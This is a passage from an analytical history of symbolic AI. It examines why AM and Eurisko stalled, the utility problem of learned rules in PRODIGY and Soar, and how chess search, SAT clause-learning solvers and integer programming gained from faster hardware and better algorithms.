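AM stored a concept's definition as a small Lisp program that tests whether an object is an example of the concept. In Lenat's example, SetOfSets, the program checks that the object is a set and that every member of it is a set. To generalise SetOfSets, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, which gives a test for a sensible concept, lists whose members are all lists. But AM did not check whether the new code meant anything. It treated the code as defining some concept more general than the old one, created a record for it, and might later look for examples.

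Lenat concluded that AM was really searching through short Lisp programs, and that the search went well because many of those programs are also mathematical ideas. McCarthy had built Lisp on mathematical foundations, so common mathematical functions can be written very briefly in it, and a small edit to one useful definition often produced another. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, call this fit between Lisp and mathematics "really a lucky accident".

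Lenat's new explanation for the fall in AM's hit rate was that its definitions had grown longer. AM built new definitions from old ones, and they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, while the operations that edited them stayed the same. A blind change to a two-line test has a fair chance of producing another meaningful test, but a blind change to half a page of code usually doesn't.

In his thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) reports adding a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, after which the program was almost as productive there as it had been with sets. If it had stalled mainly because its heuristics suited only sets, it should have done badly in geometry from the start. The result better fits the explanation that the program stalled as its definitions grew longer, since the geometry concepts were new and their definitions had not had time to grow. However, "almost as productive"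 is Lenat's judgement of his own program.

Lenat listed four things that could have restored the hit rate: new editing operations, new heuristics to guide the existing operations, a new vocabulary that would make the definitions short again, or a human expert working alongside the program. Eurisko began as an attempt to supply the new heuristics. Lenat did not consider changing the vocabulary until 1979, three years into the project.

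### Eurisko's repair

When Lenat first let AM's heuristics work on one another, the results were terrible every time. Each heuristic was two blocks of Lisp, an IF and a THEN, and many blocks were longer than a page. The mismatch between the code and the editing operations was worse than the mismatch that had stopped AM.

Lenat addressed the problem by turning code that many heuristics shared into new kinds of slots. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the common code into its definition. Eurisko later made some of these changes itself. In the chip-design work that Lenat and colleagues describe, many heuristics tested whether the current task involved simulating a certain kind of object. Eurisko created a slot called IfSimulating, after which a heuristic needed only to name the object. As such slots multiplied,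 the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations again produced a high share of useful heuristics.

Eurisko's work on ordinary Lisp code is close to a controlled test of the diagnosis. Lenat had described some Lisp functions as units, with their code divided among small labelled slots, and left others as single lumps. He writes, without giving counts, that Eurisko could almost always make meaningful changes to the divided functions but almost never to the undivided ones. The program and the task were the same, so the form of the code probably made the difference.

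With the repair, Eurisko produced a thousand new concepts in the 500-hour mathematics run, starting from about 200 concepts in set theory and number theory. Of the new concepts, 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko drew this from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding all the factorisations of a number, which is slow.

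Three of the new slots let a rule check whether a new function always gave the same answer, gave back its input unchanged, or was identical to the function it came from. Eurisko needed these checks because so many of its new functions were closely related to one of these three kinds, and some of its self-improvement therefore went into recognising useless functions it had created.

The run produced no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. This was a serious failure, since Lenat had blamed AM's stall on the lack of such heuristics. He suggests that great mathematicians had left little to find in such a well-studied field, or that his representation of the mathematics was too rigid and traditional. Neither explanation involves a shortage of machine time. Someone who blames scarce computing could still argue that 1,000 concepts is a small sample and that a powerful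 heuristic might turn up once in 100,000, which the run doesn't rule out.

Most of the successful heuristics that Eurisko found, in chip design and elsewhere, changed when a rule applied, and very few changed what the rule did. Eurisko therefore rarely acquired a new method. Lenat and colleagues left open whether this was a fact about heuristics or a defect in the program.

### A model of search cost

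In a simplified model of how the length of a definition trades off against computing power, a definition is a string with ten possible symbols for each position, and a program tries every string in turn. There are 10ⁿ strings of length *n*, so each extra symbol multiplies the work by ten. A computer a million times faster can therefore reach strings six symbols longer, whatever length the old one could reach.

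Eurisko, guided by heuristics, did much better than this. In chip design, it found one interesting device in 500 candidates. Suppose that rate holds for designs of some basic length, and that the odds multiply as designs get longer. A design three times as long would then have odds of one in 500³, or one in 125 million. The table also assumes half an hour per candidate, a pace taken from the mathematics run.

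| Length of design | Useful candidates | Time to find one on a Dolphin | On a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 500 | 10 days | 1 second |
| Twice as long | 1 in 250,000 | 14 years | 8 minutes |
| Three times | 1 in 125 million | 7,100 years | 2.6 days |
| Four times | 1 in 62.5 billion | 3.6 million years | 3.6 years |
| Five times | 1 in 31 trillion | 1.8 billion years | 1,800 years |

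Lenat wrote that if interesting devices had turned up only once in a billion candidates, the task would not have suited automation in the 1980s. At half an hour each, a billion candidates would take a Dolphin 57,000 years. The faster machine would need three weeks, so more computing power could have moved the limit he had in mind, but not far. In the model, a year of running gets the Dolphin to designs about one and a half times the basic length, and the faster machine to designs a little under four times the basic length. AM's definitions had grown by more than that when the program stalled.

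The model may underestimate the hit rate in mathematics, where useful ideas were much denser. Starting from AM's early hit rate of 62.5%, the same rule predicts a rate below 10% only once definitions are five times as long. That is consistent with what happened, but so are many other curves, and nobody recorded AM's hit rate against the length of its definitions.

A program can avoid most of this searching if it recognises useful parts and names them. With ten symbols to choose from, a definition twelve symbols long is one of a trillion possible strings. If it consists of four pieces of three symbols, and each piece is recognisably useful by itself, the program can find them in four searches of 1,000 strings each. Adding the four names to the original ten symbols gives 14, so the program then has to try at most 14⁴ ways of putting four of them together, which brings the total to about 42,000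 strings. The saving depends on judging the pieces correctly, because every useless name makes all later searches larger. Eurisko's new slots were an attempt to reduce searching in this way.

The chip-design work allows a rough comparison between more search and better guidance. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons first described devices in terms of electric charges moving through regions of semiconductor, and Eurisko quickly found several standard components, including a common type of transistor. This didn't surprise them, because they had chosen a vocabulary in which these components would be short expressions. They then switched to a coarser description of devices as arrangements of cubes of different materials, and had Eurisko search systematically.

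That search produced few useful designs. The best was a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, which came up by luck in a week-long run. Even this result needs some caution because, according to the caption to a flip-flop design in the same article, one column of that design existed only because of a bug Eurisko had introduced while "improving" itself.

When heuristics guided the choice of designs, a rule favouring symmetry led almost immediately to a device that computes two logical functions at once with only seven regions of material. Gibbons made working copies in his laboratory in April 1982. Lenat reports a similar contrast in a simulation of biological evolution, which hardly progressed when mutations were random but moved quickly when heuristics guided them. In both cases good rules helped far more than extra running time, but in mathematics the program had run short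 of good rules.

### Doubts about the diagnosis

Nearly everything so far depends on Lenat's description of how his programs worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected to this kind of dependence in their critique of AM. They argued that AI researchers too often built large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, and chose AM as their example because its techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its performance.

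Their introduction, reprinted in Derek Partridge's 1990 collection, describes how this goes wrong. Researchers were once content to write a complex program, produce one or two striking printouts and publish. Later they also stated the principles behind the program, but these did not always match the code, and some writers played down or concealed the difference. Readers then believed the theory because the program existed, and nobody examined the theory in any other way.

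If the English description of a heuristic is broader than its code, readers will overestimate how much more the program could have discovered, and will look for the cause of the stall in the wrong place.

In the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* as Ritchie and Hanna's article, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's performance to the way it represented concepts. They also ask where the meaning "really resides" in the concepts a program discovers. If their account is right, much of the meaning was in Lisp, and some was in the person reading the output. This partly concedes the critics' point, since Lenat's thesis had presented the heuristics as the source of AM's power. It doesn't show that the published rules matched the code, but AM's source code is now public, so someone could compare the two.

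The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich was still unconvinced three years later. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online discussion group, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations that Lenat had given in turn: too few heuristics, the wrong representation, and too little everyday knowledge. He complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. Lenat proposed the third in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, in which they wrote that the ultimate limit was "not what we expected (cpu time)".

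He hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics hardly mattered, and the extra work needed for brute force would have grown only polynomially with the size of the problem, not exponentially. He also thought the use of Lisp didn't matter, because AM very rarely edited its definitions in the way the SetOfSets example suggests. Lenat says that such editing was typical. AM's code and traces should be able to settle this factual disagreement.

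As evidence, Dietterich cited Wei-Min Shen of Carnegie Mellon, whose program applied a set of operations by brute force. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations without manipulating the internal form of its starting concepts. This weakens the claim that Lisp was essential. But Shen already knew what AM had found when he chose his operations, and the results Dietterich lists are all arithmetic operations, with no mention of prime numbers or unique factorisation. The hypothesis also explains AM's early discoveries better than it explains why they stopped.

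### Closure

Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko as Cyrano, thought Lenat and Brown's diagnosis was correct but incomplete. In a 1986 memo, he pointed out that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting definitions and "divisors of" only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because each gave the program new material to search and so changed its search space as it ran.

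A self-improving program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts as inputs to the procedure that made them. Haase called this requirement closure in his 1987 paper. Several of AM's heuristics met it. One restricted an interesting operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM used it to restrict addition to prime numbers, which led to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The restricted addition was itself an operation, so AM could restrict it again or combine it with something else.

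The operation that gave AM its numbers, CANONIZE, did not meet the requirement. It started from two tests for comparing a pair of objects, one of them a weaker version of the other, and looked for a way of transforming objects so that the weak test on the originals always agreed with the strict test on the results. If *p* is the weak test, *q* the strict one and *f* the transformation, then for every *x* and *y*:

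*p*(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *q*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true.

AM's strict test for comparing two collections was equality, and its weak test was whether they had the same length. CANONIZE found that if every element is replaced with the symbol T, two collections become equal exactly when they have the same length. For example, (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) are not equal, but both turn into (T, T, T). AM made a concept of the collections that contain only Ts, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

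All of AM's work on arithmetic followed from this one step, and CANONIZE never made another. Lenat's description suggests it could work on any suitable pair of tests, but according to Haase, it recognised only a few ways of altering a list that people had fixed in advance, such as changing, deleting or reordering its elements. Haase said its first success made it obsolete, because a row of identical Ts had no further structure it could use.

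He also complained that CANONIZE produced a specimen of each size, such as (T, T, T), but never the class of all collections with three elements. Lenat supplied the idea that the specimen stood for the number three when he named the concept. Lenat later wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little because he had already given it bags (collections in which order does not matter and repeats count), which are the natural inputs for arithmetic.

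Ritchie and Hanna had warned about this gap between description and code. Haase's evidence also has a weakness, because he worked partly from Lenat's published descriptions.

Cyrano's version of CANONIZE builds the classes themselves. "All lists with five elements" becomes a type, defined like every other type in the program. Operations on lists carry over to the new types, so joining two lists becomes adding two numbers. The same procedure could then group the numbers, for example by their remainders on division by five, and be applied again to the results. Haase expected Cyrano to make discoveries of this kind, but it had not done so when he wrote. He admitted that the program was not advanced enough to show how to choose among the possible new classes. He had found a place where AM's cycle was broken, but he had not shown that an unbroken cycle would keep producing anything good.

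Closure also brings back the problem of how much computation the search needs. Haase notes that the number of concepts a program can make in one pass grows polynomially with the number it starts with, but the total grows exponentially with the number of passes if the new concepts are fed back in. If AM had combined its 115 starting concepts in every ordered pair, using a single operation, it would have had about 13,000 candidates. Pairing those would give 175 million, and pairing those again about 3 × 10¹⁶. A machine a million times faster could complete the second pass in less time than the old one took for the first, but the third would still be out of reach. Dietterich's claim that brute force takes only polynomially more computation can be true for a fixed number of passes, but it doesn't help a program that is supposed to go on indefinitely.

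Haase therefore thought a discovery program needs closure to keep running, and heuristics that can improve other heuristics to keep making worthwhile discoveries.

### What more computing could delay

The fall in the hit rate is the failure that more computing power could have postponed. A program with a low hit rate still finds something if it makes enough attempts, so on a faster machine both AM and Eurisko would have made more discoveries before useful ones became too rare. In the model, though, each further increase in length requires another speedup as large as the previous one, or a large fraction of it.

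In principle, Eurisko could break out of this because it could create slots that shortened its own code. It also came closer to closure than AM. One of its heuristics recommended making specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful and sometimes a waste of time. The heuristic itself fitted that description, so Eurisko applied the heuristic to itself and got several new ones, one of them useful. The best argument for the compute-scarcity explanation from the two programs' record is that, with a longer run, Eurisko would have kept improving its vocabulary fast enough to maintain its hit rate.

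To assess this argument, we would need to know whether the 11 heuristics and 7 slots appeared steadily over the 500 hours or mostly near the beginning, but Lenat gives only the totals. Few of Eurisko's heuristics were new methods, which counts against the argument. So does Lenat's suspicion that his representation of mathematics was too rigid, because the slots were supposed to fix that.

A faster computer would not have removed other limits. Eurisko judged its fleets and circuits with simulators, and Lenat acknowledged that a discovery program cannot get beyond the knowledge in its simulator. Given a simulation of Newton's physics, the program might arrive at Newton's laws but never at Einstein's. With more running time, it would only explore the same rules more thoroughly.

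CANONIZE is the clearest case of a limit that faster computing would not have removed, because its code could not accept the concepts it had produced. If Haase read that code correctly, an unaltered AM on a modern computer would define many more concepts about numbers but would never make another step like the one from collections to numbers.

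## Why could learning more rules make a system worse?

AM and Eurisko ran short of good new ideas. PRODIGY and Soar could stall by slowing down instead, even when every rule they learned was correct and shortened the search whenever it applied.

### From a solved problem to a rule

Both programs used explanation-based learning, in which a program works out which facts the solution to a single problem depended on and writes a rule that mentions only those facts. When similar facts hold in a later problem, the rule supplies the answer without a search.

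Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, describe how Soar learned new rules, called chunks. When its existing rules did not settle what to do next, Soar set up a subgoal to resolve the question and searched for an answer. It then traced the answer back through the rules that had produced it. Suppose the answer J came from two intermediate results, which came from four facts, C, D, E and F, that Soar had before it started on the subgoal. The chunk is then "if C, D, E and F, then J". If Soar also looked at facts A and B but they contributed nothing to J, the chunk leaves them out. Soar also replaced particular objects with variables, so that the chunk could apply to other objects.

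Soar could only add chunks. It never deleted or modified them, and could not even read them, because it stored them as compiled code.

### When a rule is worth keeping

A program pays to check a rule whether or not the rule turns out to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the resulting condition: over time, the benefits of applying a rule must outweigh the costs of testing whether it applies. The failure to meet this condition became known as the utility problem. Steven Minton, who studied it in PRODIGY and published *Quantitative results concerning the utility of explanation-based learning* (1990), expressed the value of a rule as:

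utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

A rule might take 15 milliseconds to check at every decision and save 200 milliseconds in the 5% of decisions where it applies. It then saves an average of 10 milliseconds per decision, so it slows the program by 5. A machine twice as fast would halve all these times, and the rule would still slow the program by 2.5 milliseconds per decision. To break even on the original machine, the rule would have to apply in 7.5% of decisions or take only 10 milliseconds to check.

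A faster machine can still help indirectly if people use it for harder problems. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, cites a break-even condition from Oren Etzioni, another member of the PRODIGY group. If each step of a search costs *c* without the rules and *c* + *m* with them, and the rules cut the number of steps from *n* to *n*′, they save time only when:

(*c* + *m*) × *n*′ < *c* × *n*

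A rule can slow a program down on small problems and speed it up on large ones. Suppose a search has three options at each point and a rule always eliminates one of them, but checking the rule makes each step ten times slower. For plans five moves long, the rule cuts the possibilities from 243 to 32, a factor of 7.6, which is not enough to make up for the slower steps. For plans ten moves long, it cuts them from 59,049 to 1,024, a factor of 58, and the program runs nearly six times faster.

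PRODIGY was designed to keep only rules that saved more time than they took to check. It learned selectively, simplified the conditions of its rules to make them faster to check, and discarded rules that slowed it down. But a rule's value also depends on which other rules the program has. If two useful rules eliminate the same dead ends, the second takes time to check and saves none. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, therefore defined a rule's utility relative to the particular planner that would receive it. They also criticised PRODIGY for estimating some features of the whole range of problems from a single example. Their own program adopted only rules that had a high probability of improving planning.

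Doorenbos had a more basic objection to throwing rules away. If every rule makes matching slower, and a program keeps only the rules that save more time than they add, soon hardly any new rules will qualify. The program avoids the slowdown but still stalls, because it can't learn large amounts of knowledge.

### Rules that were too expensive to check

Tambe and colleagues measured the problem in eight small tasks. Chunking always cut the number of actions Soar needed, by factors of 5 to 14. In four tasks, the time spent matching rules also fell, by a factor of 5 to 10. In the other four, it stayed about the same or rose. The worst was a magic-square puzzle, in which Soar learned only five chunks. It needed 6.6 times fewer actions, but each took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long overall. The problem was severe but rare, since these four were the only such tasks the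 researchers had found among several dozen in Soar's history.

One of the tasks, finding a route across a grid, shows what went wrong. Each point connects to four neighbours, and Soar has to reach a point four moves away. With good guidance, it considers four options at each move, or 16 in all. It learns a chunk that amounts to "if some path of length four leads from here to the goal, take its first step". The chunk doesn't include the guidance that made the original search quick, so to check whether the chunk applies, the matcher follows every path of length four, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches.

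For a path of length *p*, the number of partial matches is (4^(*p*+1) − 4)/3, or about 1.4 million at ten moves. Each extra move multiplies the work by about four, so a machine a million times faster could manage paths only about ten moves longer in the same time. Tambe and colleagues likewise rejected massive parallelism as a remedy, because some chunk could exceed the machine's capacity, whatever its size.

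They instead restricted what Soar's rules could express. In the original version, a point had one relation, "connected", with up to four values. In the restricted version, each relation could have only one value, so a point had separate links for up, down, left and right. The chunk now described one route, such as up, right, up, right, and checking it took only four partial matches. The work of matching any chunk grew linearly with its number of conditions rather than exponentially.

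The new chunks were less general, so Soar needed more of them. A path of four moves can end at 25 different points, and Soar would need a chunk for each. Together, those 25 chunks would still produce only about 100 partial matches, compared with 340 for the single general chunk. The general chunk produced more because it found all 256 paths to those points, when one path to each would have been enough. For paths of ten moves, the totals are about 1,200 for the specific chunks and 1.4 million for the general one.

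The restriction worked in all four problem tasks. The table gives total running times in seconds for three of them, with the number of chunks in brackets.

| Task | Before learning, original version | After learning, original version | After learning, restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 | 34.6 (11) | 8.9 (86) |
| Two queens | 4.5 | 13.5 (3) | 0.4 (3) |
| Magic square | 13.9 | 18.7 (5) | 2.7 (5) |

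This repair changed the design and needed no new hardware, but it had drawbacks. In a task where every path leads to a different place, the restricted version needs an exponential number of chunks and ends up doing as much matching as the general chunk did. The matching work at least grows gradually, as Soar meets new cases, rather than all at once. People also had to rewrite existing programs to fit the restriction, although converting one with about 450 rules took only two days.

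Kim and Rosenbloom point out in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* that most other methods for speeding up learned rules could not guarantee that using a rule would take no more computation than the problem solving that produced it. Their method guaranteed this without restricting what Soar could express.

### A hundred thousand cheap rules

Even rules that each take little time to match can slow a system down when there are many of them. In the grid task, 142 restricted chunks roughly doubled the time Soar took per action. Tambe and colleagues thought parallel computers might handle this kind of growth, since many such rules are easy to divide among processors. More computing could therefore have helped here. Doorenbos agreed that with one processor per rule, matching need not slow down until the processors ran out, but he looked for a solution on a single processor.

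He took seven systems that various people had written in Soar and had each learn at least 100,000 rules by solving a long series of generated problems. All used Rete, one of the best matching algorithms available. Rete saves partial matches between steps, and when several rules begin with the same conditions, it checks those conditions only once. Even so, matching time grew in direct proportion to the number of rules.

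Much of this work was useless. Rete stored the conditions of its rules as a network, in which each junction combined a partial match with a fact that fit the next condition. When a new fact arrived, Rete ran every junction that could use a fact of that kind, even those with no partial match to combine it with. It also ran junctions when a partial match arrived but there were no suitable facts to combine it with. These useless operations became more numerous as the number of rules grew.

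Doorenbos's improved algorithm, Rete/UL, disconnects a junction from one of its inputs while the other is empty and reconnects it when something arrives at the empty input. With 100,000 rules, this made matching about a hundred times faster. In six of the seven systems, matching time no longer grew as rules were added, and in the seventh it grew considerably less.

He then timed each system on a set of test problems before and after it had learned its 100,000 or more rules:

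| System | Effect of learning with Rete | Effect of learning with Rete/UL |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 2.0 times slower | 4.3 times faster |
| Dispatcher | 1.4 times slower | 3.4 times faster |
| Merle | 11 times slower | 1.5 times faster |
| Sched | 16 times slower | 1.3 times faster |
| Radar | 40 times slower | 4.7 times slower |
| SCA-Fixed | 49 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
| SCA-Random | 40 times slower | 2.1 times slower |

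The last three systems learned in order to classify things more accurately, so a modest slowdown was acceptable. The first four learned in order to run faster, and all of them did with Rete/UL. Assembler's result is the least surprising, because its test problems came from the set it had trained on. This was a fair test for a system meant to plan the assembly of many identical circuit boards, but it shows little about how the system would perform on new problems.

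In Minton's formula, faster hardware reduces the time a rule saves and the time spent checking it by the same factor, while a better matcher mainly reduces the checking time. If the rule in the earlier example took 1.5 milliseconds to check instead of 15, its net loss of 5 milliseconds would become a gain of 8.5. At the rate of hardware progress Moravec described in 1976, a factor of ten every five years, a hundredfold speedup would have taken a decade, and all seven systems would still have been slower with their learned rules than without them on the same problems.

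Doorenbos did not claim to have solved the problem completely. In a sufficiently expressive language, matching even one rule can take exponential time in the worst case. He also found that the form of the rules was not enough to predict how much work matching them would take. SCA-Fixed and SCA-Random used the same representation, but SCA-Fixed always examined the same features of an example, while SCA-Random chose a different set each time. In SCA-Random, more partial matches succeeded as the rules accumulated, and disconnecting idle junctions could not remove that work.

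### The cost of deciding how long to think

Finding a faster way to match a rule could also take too long. The order in which a matcher checks a rule's conditions affects how long matching takes, so Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best order. It made Soar two to three times faster per action in the four problem tasks, but it could take up to an hour to order the conditions of a single rule. Soar kept using a quick method that often gave a worse order.

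The same difficulty arises whenever a program reasons about its own reasoning. Thinking longer may lead to a better decision, but it takes time, so the program should first decide whether it is worthwhile. Deciding that also takes time, so the program should first decide whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each further computation as an action that takes time. It is worth doing if the expected improvement in the program's eventual choice outweighs the harm done by the delay. To avoid an endless regress of deliberating about deliberation, they used a quick, approximate estimate of this value and did not deliberate about the estimate itself. The program can learn the estimate from experience, as in *Adaptive Learning of Decision-Theoretic Search Control Knowledge* (Wefald and Russell, 1989). It is not guaranteed to use its time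 perfectly, but the overhead is small and predictable.

Eurisko's time limits were a cruder answer to the same problem. Tambe and colleagues refused to put a time limit on Soar's matcher, because it might cut off a rule at a critical moment while the rule was controlling an external device. They also rejected a fixed procedure for weighing the advantages and drawbacks of rules, because its designers could not foresee every situation. Soar could not weigh them through ordinary problem solving either, because it could not inspect its own rules.

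Faster hardware does not remove the regress, because it speeds up both the reasoning and the reasoning about reasoning. It does help a system meet an external deadline, such as stopping a robot before it hits a wall.

### Who made the repairs

The slowdown was largely a design fault. Soar's chunks could require far more search than the work they replaced, and Rete did a lot of matching that could not succeed. In both cases a different symbolic design did much better on the same machines, as the architectural-error explanation predicts. But these results also count against the broader claim that symbolic systems would inevitably slow down as they learned more rules.

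The repaired systems still did not improve themselves without limit. A chunk records the result of work Soar could already do, so it speeds up solutions, but by itself it can make a new kind of problem solvable only by saving time. Once a program has rules for every decision in a task, it has no search left to eliminate. In Dispatcher, more than 100,000 learned rules and a much better matcher together made the program about four times faster at the kind of problem it had practised.

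People made the changes to the representation and the matcher that produced the largest gains. PRODIGY could measure its rules and drop the bad ones, but Soar could neither read its chunks nor alter the matcher that checked them. So however long Soar ran, it could not have discovered the Rete/UL matcher and installed it.

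## Which symbolic methods improved greatly with more computing?

AM, Eurisko, Soar and PRODIGY were only one branch of symbolic AI. Other programs that apply hand-written procedures to explicit structures have become far more powerful as computers got faster, so being symbolic does not in itself prevent a method from using more computation. For two of these methods, researchers have also run the old designs on new machines, which nobody has yet done properly for Eurisko.

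### Chess

A chess program searches a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is by adding up features such as the pieces on each side and the safety of the king. Searching further ahead helps because the program works out more of the consequences directly and relies less on the estimate.

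A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the work of a naive search by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work by abandoning a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative. At best, it cuts the multiplier to about the square root of 35, or roughly six. At that rate, a machine ten million times faster can look about nine half-moves further ahead.

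Moravec (1998) reports in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore also grew ten-million-fold over forty years. Between 1956 and 1997, their rating on the human scale rose from about 800 to over 2700, the level of the world champion. If search alone had produced this rise, each extra half-move of search would have been worth about 200 points, enough for the stronger player to score roughly three points out of four. The true figure must be lower, because Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

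IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of 14 half-moves. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two positions a second. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed about three million MIPS to match Deep Blue. If each extra half-move multiplies the work by six, the same search on a one-MIPS machine would have reached only about six half-moves in the same time, so fast hardware was indispensable.

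It was not enough, though. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, include the line "Chip speed is secondary". They wanted to put every evaluation term from chess books on a single chip, along with terms to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. An evaluation term built into a circuit adds little to search time, so they largely avoided the trade-off between knowledge and speed found in PRODIGY and Soar. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of the builders, credit the chips and the parallel machine, as well as the complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games, and search extensions, which follow some lines of play more deeply than others. They do not measure each one's contribution separately.

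Later programs kept searching but replaced the hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero learned its evaluation through self-play. Stockfish, a leading open-source program, adopted a small neural network in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written evaluation terms, but it still chooses moves by alpha-beta search. In chess, symbolic search kept benefiting from faster machines long after hand-written knowledge had become a handicap, which is largely consistent with Sutton's essay.

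The computing needed to search deeper in chess grows exponentially, as does the computing needed to find longer definitions in the model of Eurisko's search. Chess programs still succeeded because each extra half-move of depth brought a worthwhile gain, and looking about 14 half-moves ahead was enough to beat the champion.

### Satisfiability and clause learning

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses, such as "*a* or not-*b* or *c*", and tries to find true or false values for the variables that make every clause hold, or to prove that none exist. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware designs. A problem with *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values, so a solver has to rule out most of them without trying them.

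In the early 1990s, the dominant method that could guarantee an answer was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. DPLL guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the clauses then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes its most recent guess.

DPLL keeps no record of why it failed. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not-*a* or not-*d* or *e*" and "not-*a* or not-*d* or not-*e*". The solver makes *a* true, guesses values for twenty unrelated variables, and then makes *d* true. Now *e* has to be both true and false, so DPLL changes *d* to false and continues. But if later contradictions force it to change the twenty unrelated guesses, it can try *d* as true again under each new combination and reach the same contradiction up to about a million times.

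A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to its causes and adds a new clause, "not-*a* or not-*d*". It then jumps back to the point where it chose *a* and concludes that *d* must be false. PRODIGY learned from its failures in a similar way. SAT solvers also face a similar utility problem, because every learned clause takes time to check. Their designers responded with data structures that let the solver ignore most clauses at any moment, and with rules for deleting unhelpful clauses.

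A learned clause has the same form as the original ones, so the solver can immediately use it to derive others. This is a limited version of the closure that Haase wanted from a discovery program, because every learned clause follows from the original list and the solver never acquires a new concept.

### The Time Leap Challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the contributions of hardware and algorithms over two decades. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

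| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvers from 1996–2003** | 53 | 80 |
| **Solvers from 2016–2019** | 94 | 191 |

A four-way comparison like this one would settle the argument about Eurisko. The faster computer alone added 27 solved problems and the newer solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The older solvers could make only limited use of the extra speed.

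The group of new solvers on the old computer and the group of old solvers on the new computer each solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one member solved. Fichte and colleagues therefore saw a slight advantage for the newer algorithms but no clear winner.

The results for individual solvers show more about why the design matters. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote some of these solvers, implementing methods from several periods in a uniform style without special tricks.

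| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's DPLL | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth's DPLL with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Knuth's clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Satz (1998), based on DPLL | 7 | 9 |
| Grasp (1996), clause learning | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003), clause learning | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016), clause learning | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat19 (2019), clause learning | 77 | 195 |

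Twenty years of faster hardware did not raise the score of Knuth's plain DPLL solver and barely raised that of Satz, but it tripled the score of his clause-learning solver. Grasp solved more problems on a 1999 computer than any of the DPLL solvers did on the 2019 machine. On these problems, at least, clause learning, an idea from 1996, improved results more than two decades of faster hardware did.

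Techniques other than clause learning also mattered. Preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins, raised DPLL's score on the new machine from 4 to 45. Grasp already had clause learning, yet it solved only three more problems on the new hardware. MapleSat19, the best solver on the new computer, was the worst of the recent three on the old one, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern machines. A team designing for a 1999 computer might have done better on the old machine.

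Fichte and colleagues picked problems that were hard enough to be interesting but not hopeless for old solvers, and they warn that the findings might not carry over to other sets. With only 200 problems, the recent solvers on the new computer had little room to score higher, so the experiment may understate the combined gain from better algorithms and hardware.

### Integer programming

An integer program is a problem of choosing the best whole numbers under linear constraints, such as how many trucks to send on each route at the lowest cost. Solvers use branch and bound. They first allow fractions, which makes the problem much easier and gives a bound that no whole-number solution can beat. If the answer is 2.5 trucks on a route, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most two trucks and another with at least three. It discards any branch whose bound is no better than a whole-number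 solution already found. Extra constraints called cutting planes tighten the bounds by excluding fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best commercial solvers from the two ends of that period. They estimated the speedup from hardware and from algorithms separately:

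| | Faster hardware | Better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (fractions allowed) | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times |
| Integer programs | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

These averages leave out the problems that the old solvers could not finish within 24 hours. Even on a modern computer, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 integer programs in a standard collection. The new solvers typically solved each of these in less than two minutes.

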